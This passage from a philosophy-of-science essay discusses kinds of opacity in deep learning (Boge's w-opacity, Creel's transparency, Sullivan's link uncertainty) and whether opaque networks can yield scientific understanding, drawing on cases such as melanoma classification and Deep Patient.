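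Neither Creel nor Boge makes the connection, but the arms are the sort of thing Boge means by what a network has learned, because they are a feature of the data that helps drive the network's success. Creel therefore seems to have already dealt with a "what was learned" question in 2020, without giving it a category of its own. Stein and Raidl (2026) read her in much the same way in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They define "prediction opacity" as not knowing which real-world patterns a trained network encodes, and list Creel among the philosophers who have analysed how to counteract it.

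However, her footnote only partly answers Boge's question. Suppose physicists had an exact formula for the Higgs network's output in terms of its 21 measurements. They would know the learned procedure, but might not recognise that part of the formula calculates the mass of a decaying particle. So whether functional transparency removes w-opacity depends on the terms used to state the algorithm. Boge's category makes it easier to see that interpreting the formula is a further task.

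H-opacity does not fit neatly into Creel's scheme either. Stein and Raidl argue that researchers can have full access to the training procedure, including the update rule, and still not understand how the weights develop or why training reached one solution rather than another. They treat training as a complex system, like those natural scientists study, in which each update affects the next and small differences in the initial weights or the data can lead to very different results.

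Creel's discussion of the dumbbells also anticipates Boge's later worry that researchers may mistake a real but unfamiliar feature for an error. The Google researchers wrote that the network had failed to distil the "essence" of a dumbbell. Creel objects that they assumed their own concept of a dumbbell was the right one, even though people make dumbbells to lift them. The researchers could still recognise the arm, whereas Boge is concerned with features for which researchers have no concept.

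### LIME and the aims of explainable AI

Creel's other example of a method that reduces opacity is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. Suppose a system diagnoses flu by weighing hundreds or thousands of small factors, and a doctor wants to know why it gave that diagnosis to a particular patient. LIME examines how the system's output f changes for inputs z close to the patient's record x, and fits a simple linear approximation:

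f(z) ≈ a₀ + a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ, for z near x.

It keeps most of the coefficients a₁, …, aₙ at zero, so the doctor gets a short list of reasons, such as sneezing, a headache and no fatigue.

Creel regards this as partial functional transparency. The list gives the part of the system's decision-making that matters for this patient, in terms a doctor can use. It provides no structural or run transparency, because the diagnostic system itself never builds a linear model. Humphreys' account cannot explain why such a list would help, since the list does not show the steps of the computation. But a full record of those steps would be useless to the doctor, while the list could expose a strange correlation, such as Creel's imagined case of toe injuries mattering in predicting short-sightedness.

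LIME identifies the features that mattered for one prediction, so it also answers a local version of Boge's question about what a network has learned. Creel puts LIME under functional transparency and DeepDream under run transparency, although both show which features a classifier relies on.

Creel judges a method by whether it provides the transparency that a task requires. Boge (2025), in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, goes further and considers why people want an explanation. The proximate aim of XAI is to explain some aspect of a machine-learning system to somebody with an interest in it. The ultimate aim depends on where people use the system. In medical practice, it is to save lives, and an explanation may help by persuading patients to accept the safer method. Boge reports that a conference speaker asked the audience to choose between a human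 surgeon, with a 15% risk of death, and a robot whose workings nobody knew, with a 2% risk, and all but one chose the human. When a company uses software to screen job applicants, the ultimate aim is to establish who is responsible for a bad decision.

Boge argues that in science the ultimate aim is to understand phenomena. By this standard, the flu list could be enough for a doctor but not for a virologist, although it describes the system equally well to both. Boge sketches two ways XAI could help the virologist. Scientists might study how the system makes its predictions and learn a new way of approaching the phenomenon. Or they might use XAI to find which variables matter, and then build an explanatory model that reproduces the predictions. Physicists have begun to try the second approach, for instance by searching for human-readable quantities that lead to the same decisions as a network,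 though so far on well-understood test data.

Not all scientists seem to have understanding as their ultimate aim. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, points out that cancer researchers also want to sort tumours into molecular classes, which they can check against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing any mechanism. Boge would call this sorting a proximate aim that eventually serves understanding. That may be true of science as a whole, but it is little help to a research team deciding how much transparency it needs.

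### Is w-opacity new?

Boge claims that w-opacity has no counterpart in computer simulations or, as far as he can tell, in other scientific models. His reason is that a simulation's algorithm alone, and not the data scientists use to start it, determines how its initial values lead to its results. The same seems true of a trained network, whose parameters fix its output for every input. But people write a simulation after deciding how to describe the target phenomenon, whereas a network's parameters come from data and may reflect patterns that nobody has described.

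Simulations can still raise a similar problem. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses a broader notion of opacity, on which a simulation is opaque if its modellers are uncertain why it works. Lenhard and Winsberg had something like this in mind when they called a climate model transparent only if people can tell how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures. Modellers who cannot tell this at least have a list of candidate explanations, because they or their colleagues built and named the sub-models. Boge mentions a climate simulation from the 1950s that modellers stabilised by assuming that the atmosphere conserves kinetic energy. This assumption contradicts physics, but the modellers knew they had made it.

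Boge's claim also holds up when deep learning is compared with Balmer's formula for spectral lines. The formula clearly relied on whole numbers, and the mystery was why they should matter. With a deep network, scientists may not know which quantities the output depends on. Boge explicitly separates this question from the search for an underlying mechanism, which scientists face with any new data.

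The claim looks weaker if we compare deep learning with other kinds of machine learning. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard (2023) calls a network "inference-opaque" if experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is "training-opaque" if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data, which is close to h-opacity. He looks for the sources of each kind of opacity by taking models that people generally consider transparent, such as small decision trees, and asking whether adding one typical property of deep networks would make them opaque.

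| Added property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | No | No |
| Non-linear functions | No | No |
| Parameters without a defined meaning | No | No |
| Training on small batches, one after another | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference |

Søgaard concludes that neither of these two kinds of opacity is unique to deep networks, since other learning methods also produce very large models or depend on the order of the data. His conclusion about parameters without a defined meaning is relevant to Boge's c-instrumentality. He compares hidden units to physical quantities such as momentum, which combine other variables but are still understandable. He argues that such combinations become hard to understand only when they combine too many variables in too complicated a way.

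This does not quite refute Boge, because inference-opacity and w-opacity are different. Søgaard himself allows that they must differ if w-opacity is unique to deep networks. His definition of inference-opacity concerns what experts can say by inspecting a model, and Chang and colleagues did not need to inspect one in their particle-physics study. But that study also counts against the claim that w-opacity is unique to deep networks, because they had to work out that even a classifier without hidden layers was using rapidity. If physicists can be unsure what such a simple classifier has learned, w-opacity does not require a deep network, although depth and size probably make it much worse.

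The idea behind w-opacity also partly predates 2022. In *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (2017), Alvarado and Humphreys argued that a computer's representations can have features that match no familiar concept in language. Ratti quotes them as asking whether some of these representations are "permanently unknowable". In later work, Humphreys described a deep network's representations as distributed, because many units together represent one feature and each unit helps represent many. He also called them implicit, because people would have to infer what they refer to and often do not know how.

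"Representational opacity" comes close to w-opacity, but as Ratti explains it, Humphreys' term also covers ignorance of how the network constructs its representations, which Boge assigns to h-opacity. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, warns that "representation" means different things in different fields. AI researchers may use it for a pattern of activity in a network, which need not stand for anything in the world. Boge avoids some of this difficulty by asking about features of the data. He is also less pessimistic than the phrase "permanently unknowable" suggests, since he does not rule out that scientists will find the concepts they need.

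## Sullivan's link uncertainty, and what prevents understanding

Boge worries that scientists may lack concepts for what a network has learned. Sullivan grants that deep networks are opaque, but thinks the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting a model to the world.

### Implementation black boxes

Sullivan uses "implementation black box" for hidden detail about how a program carries out its steps. One of her examples is the factorial, n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1. A recursive program computes 7! by postponing every multiplication until it has counted down to 1, while an iterative program keeps a running product. Both return 5,040. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials can ignore the difference, because it has no effect on the predicted climate. It does matter to a programmer who wants to check the state of the calculation halfway through,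 since only the iterative version allows this.

Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation also has black boxes of this kind. People can see how mild preferences could produce segregation without knowing which coin moved when, or which programming language a later version uses.

Deep networks are much more opaque. A modeller cannot predict which data will matter most, and some training methods randomly switch off parts of the network, so the modeller does not even know which weights are active in a given round. Sullivan regards this as more of the same kind of ignorance. Modellers still know how they trained and tested the network, and they can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected its classification. Such a map could show that a classifier meant to tell wolves from dogs is responding to snow in the background.

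Sullivan makes one exception, for cases where people know only a model's inputs and outputs and so understand very little from it. Someone who saw scattered dots go into Schelling's model and clustered dots come out would learn nothing about preferences for neighbours. Background knowledge can sometimes make up for this. For example, a person who knows what factorials are can safely use a machine that computes them without knowing how it works. She thinks the exception doesn't apply to deep networks, because their makers know the general method they use.

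But that knowledge is much the same for every network, whether it classifies moles or galaxies. Sullivan replies that Schelling's rule is general too, because it could apply to any kind of clustering. The comparison is not very convincing, because Schelling's rule suggests a possible cause of segregation, whereas knowing that a program reduced its errors step by step does not suggest a cause of anything outside the computer.

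### Melanoma, Deep Patient and the face study

To show that evidence makes the difference, Sullivan compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

The first network classifies images of moles. Esteva and colleagues trained it on labelled pictures and reported in 2017 that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is likely to be cancerous, and they order biopsies on that basis. Sullivan concludes that the network can help them understand and explain why a particular mole needs attention. The training images showed mostly white skin, so the network is unreliable for other patients. She thinks this limits the understanding to part of the population but does not remove it.

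The second network, Deep Patient, predicts disease from medical records. Miotto and colleagues at Mount Sinai trained it on more than 700,000 patients and tested its predictions on 76,214 of them, for 78 conditions that included schizophrenia and severe diabetes. It raised predictive accuracy by 15%. Medical knowledge guided the design. For instance, the researchers left out HIV because infection depends so much on behaviour. Yet the network had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected the cause was that doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests reveals little about who has it. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. She thinks it identifies possible connections with a disease, which clinical trials or long-term studies would have to confirm.

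In the third case, Wang and Kosinski (2018) trained a network to infer sexual orientation from photographs of white Americans on dating websites. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time, and a lesbian from a straight woman 83% of the time. Wang and Kosinski took this to support the theory that exposure to hormones before birth influences sexual orientation. The theory predicts that gay people will have facial features less typical of their gender. Sullivan calls the link uncertainty here "vast". Many of the features the network tracked were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, and other research counts against the theory. If outside evidence had supported the theory, she says, the same opaque network could have contributed to understanding.

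The comparison gives good reason to think that evidence matters. But as Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart have pointed out, it does not show that opacity is harmless, because evidence and opacity could both matter.

### How far Boge agrees

In 2022, Boge drew on Sullivan's article, which first appeared in 2019. He called his three steps from prediction to understanding compatible with her account of link uncertainty. The third step, which connects whatever the network represents to an underlying mechanism, requires the sort of evidence she has in mind. He also quoted her remarks on the checkerboard and accepted that h-opacity, or ignorance of how a network learns, need not prevent understanding. From this he reasoned that if understanding still fails, something else must be responsible, and he proposed w-opacity, or ignorance of what the network has learned.

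Boge is more critical in his article for *Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie 2025*, where he says Sullivan's view "does not go far enough". His reason is again w-opacity, and he credits the objection to his 2022 article. The two statements are consistent, because scientists may need evidence to take the third step, as Sullivan argues, and may also get stuck at the second, as Boge argues.

### Which features need linking?

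Researchers who tested Schelling's model at least knew which mechanism to look for. Can evidence link a network to the world if nobody knows which of its learned features need linking?

Whether researchers need to know about the features a network uses depends on what their evidence is supposed to support. They can find out whether Deep Patient's predictions are correct by waiting to see who falls ill, without knowing anything about the features. But to find out whether those features cause the disease or merely accompany it, they need some idea of what the features are.

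Sullivan's verdicts on all three cases depend on information about what the networks had learned. The melanoma case looks straightforward because dermatologists can list the plausible features in advance. But if the network had relied partly on pen marks that doctors drew beside suspicious moles, the medical evidence about moles would be just as good, yet it would not support what the network was doing. Sullivan doubts the face study because the network tracked grooming, and Deep Patient because it seemed to track screening. The three networks may be equally h-opaque, but researchers knew more about the features used by some than by others. Her comparison therefore does not separate link uncertainty from w-opacity.

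In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan (2022) replies to Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, who had distinguished details that never matter, such as the colour of ink on a map, from features that can matter, such as the map's topology. She answers that relevance always depends on what one wants to understand. Even the programming language matters to someone who studies how software fails in use. She states that people must know an algorithm's general goal, though how it achieves that goal can often stay hidden. She also allows that the importance of different features becomes "more salient" when scientists try to reduce link uncertainty.

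This brings her close to Boge, since both now accept that scientists may need to know which features a network uses. They differ partly over whether to call ignorance of this a kind of opacity or a source of link uncertainty. Sullivan still describes the problem as largely external, to be solved by looking for outside evidence and comparing models. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), she adds that non-epistemic values help determine when opacity is a problem, even if the researchers' interests stay the same.

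In Boge's hardest case, an unsupervised network, used with little guidance from theory, makes an unexpected discovery that requires radically new concepts. None of Sullivan's three examples is like this. Esteva and colleagues supplied diagnoses as labels, and Wang and Kosinski used people's own descriptions of their orientation. Deep Patient comes closest, since Miotto and colleagues described its summary of each patient as an "unsupervised representation", but they used it to predict 78 conditions that doctors could already diagnose. Her examples therefore do not show whether outside evidence would be enough in Boge's case, which is still hypothetical.

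Sullivan could perhaps apply her exception to such a discovery. Physicists would know how they had trained the network, but they would know only inputs and outputs when it came to the anomaly. She would then have to give up the claim that general knowledge of training is enough to keep deep networks out of the exception.

### Does understanding with a network require understanding it?

Räz and Beisbart reject Sullivan's claim that opacity does little harm. They point out that a person who does not know how a program computes factorials still has a short rule that gives the right answer for any number. Nobody has a rule like this for recognising handwritten digits. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and people have labelled only a minute fraction of them. The trained network computes a definite function, but it is far too complicated for anybody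 to know in the way they know the factorial.

They also have doubts about saliency maps. A saliency map shows how the output would respond to small changes in one image, and may reveal little about other images. Some widely used methods failed basic tests of whether their maps depended on the trained network and its data.

Räz and Beisbart's main argument concerns generalisation, a network's success on data it has not seen. Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels in some standard sets of training images and found that networks could still learn to reproduce the shuffled labels. Networks of this type can therefore memorise nonsense. Räz and Beisbart say that researchers can only partly explain why these networks pick up useful patterns when the labels are correct, and that without a better explanation, scientists cannot rule out that a network succeeds for the wrong reasons.

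Räz and Beisbart cite a model that researchers built to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Sullivan discusses the same research. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals were already giving them treatment that lowered their risk of death. Räz and Beisbart take this to show why scientists must understand their models, while Sullivan takes it to show that a model can capture a real connection in the data and still not represent what its users care about.

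The example fits Boge's view better than it fits the argument about generalisation. The model would have kept making accurate predictions for new patients as long as hospitals treated them in the same way, so a mathematical guarantee of good performance on similar data would not have exposed the problem. Researchers needed to know that the model had learned to associate asthma with survival, and why the association held.

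Räz and Beisbart accept a weaker version of Sullivan's claim. They agree that networks can improve objectual understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a subject are related, where some of these relations may be mere correlations. They deny that networks provide explanatory understanding, which is understanding why something happens, unless scientists understand the networks better than they do now.

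According to Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, explanatory understanding requires a scientist to have an explanation that is correct in its central respects. The scientist must also accept the explanation, be justified in accepting it, and be able to reason with it, for instance by working out what would happen if conditions changed.

Suppose a network predicts a thunderstorm. Without further study, a meteorologist can only reconstruct the inference roughly like this: the atmosphere is in a certain state, the network correctly turns present states into future ones, and therefore there will be a thunderstorm. This is a good prediction, but it includes no law or mechanism. An ordinary weather simulation may be just as hard to follow, yet meteorologists know that it contains the equations of fluid flow because people put them there. Beisbart concludes that the real problem is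 the lack of a description of what the network does in terms of the phenomenon, rather than opacity in Humphreys' sense. This is close to what Boge says scientists lack.

Networks can contain explanations. Lemos and colleagues trained one on planetary orbits and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and assumed Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

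Beisbart argues that scientists might have strong evidence that a network accurately tracks correlations, and so very little link uncertainty, without being any closer to an explanation. Sullivan could answer that they would still lack evidence about causes, but Beisbart finds her definition unclear on this point. He broadly agrees with Boge's three steps, and adds that researchers who find an explanation inside a network must also check that the network uses it to make its predictions.

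Beisbart also describes a method that works without detailed knowledge of a model's interior. Knüsel and Baumberger trained a simpler kind of machine-learning model on global temperatures and on the factors that change how much energy the atmosphere gains or loses. The model reproduced the observed warming only when human influence was included. This supports the view that people have caused at least part of the warming, provided that no other relevant factor changed at the same time. It is a good example for Sullivan because the researchers learned something about the world by varying inputs and comparing outputs. But they could do so only because human influence was already one of their variables. They could not have tested a combination of inputs that nobody had thought of in this way.

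### Do networks represent anything?

Boge's 2022 argument gives a further reason for doubt. If weights have no meaning, a network may not represent its target phenomenon at all, and it would be unclear what the evidence is supposed to link. In *Do Machine Learning Models Represent Their Targets?*, Sullivan (2023) compares networks to toy models, the very simple and unrealistic models that scientists use to study one aspect of a phenomenon. Schelling's board resembles no real city, but people who know how to interpret it can draw true conclusions about cities. Similarly, a photograph with inverted colours still represents its subject to anyone who knows how to change them back.

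She applies this to the melanoma network in two stages. An interpretability method first translates the network's weights into recognisable features, such as differences in pigmentation. Scientists then turn these into a claim about patients, for instance that such differences may indicate cancer. Individual weights can remain meaningless, as Boge says they are, as long as the overall features can be interpreted. But the first stage works only if people can recognise the features. Sullivan grants that the right interpretation may be unknown, and that opacity might start to matter at that point. Duede also holds that networks represent their targets, and he regards them as highly idealised models.

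Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, thinks the comparison with toy models fails because people who use a toy model reason about its parts as standing for things in the world, while people who use a typical network just read off its output. Kieval adds that methods for interpreting a network after training mainly explain the network, and may not give scientists a representation they can reason with.

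He makes an exception for networks whose design reflects knowledge of the subject. AlphaFold2, for example, pushes its estimates of distances within a protein to obey the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Constraints like this give researchers some reason to think that the network has learned real structure, even if they cannot say exactly what. This is probably the best answer to how one could support a link without knowing the features. It would be of limited help in Boge's hardest case, since researchers exploring without much theory have fewer constraints to build in. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, even argue that building machine-learning models mostly does not depend on theories of the subject matter.

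Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, also rejects the comparison with toy models and argues that Sullivan overstates how much networks explain. Räz and Beisbart had made a related complaint that Deep Patient shows that one can predict schizophrenia from medical records, but does not suggest how the disorder could arise. Jensen proposes that we treat networks as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without explaining them. Boge had already compared networks to one such model, the Rydberg formula for spectral lines.

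Jensen holds that a network that has learned from data already has an empirical connection to the world, but that scientists do not know the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies it has found. She calls this "mechanism uncertainty". The term seems to describe Deep Patient better than "link uncertainty", since the network's predictions are clearly related to disease. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives a reason to expect the problem to be common. Many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same patterns in the complex observational data on which machine learning does best, so accurate prediction is not enough to show which mechanism is at work.

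However, mechanism uncertainty does not replace w-opacity. Scientists must identify a dependency before they can look for the mechanism behind it, and a network can make successful predictions before anyone has identified the dependency.
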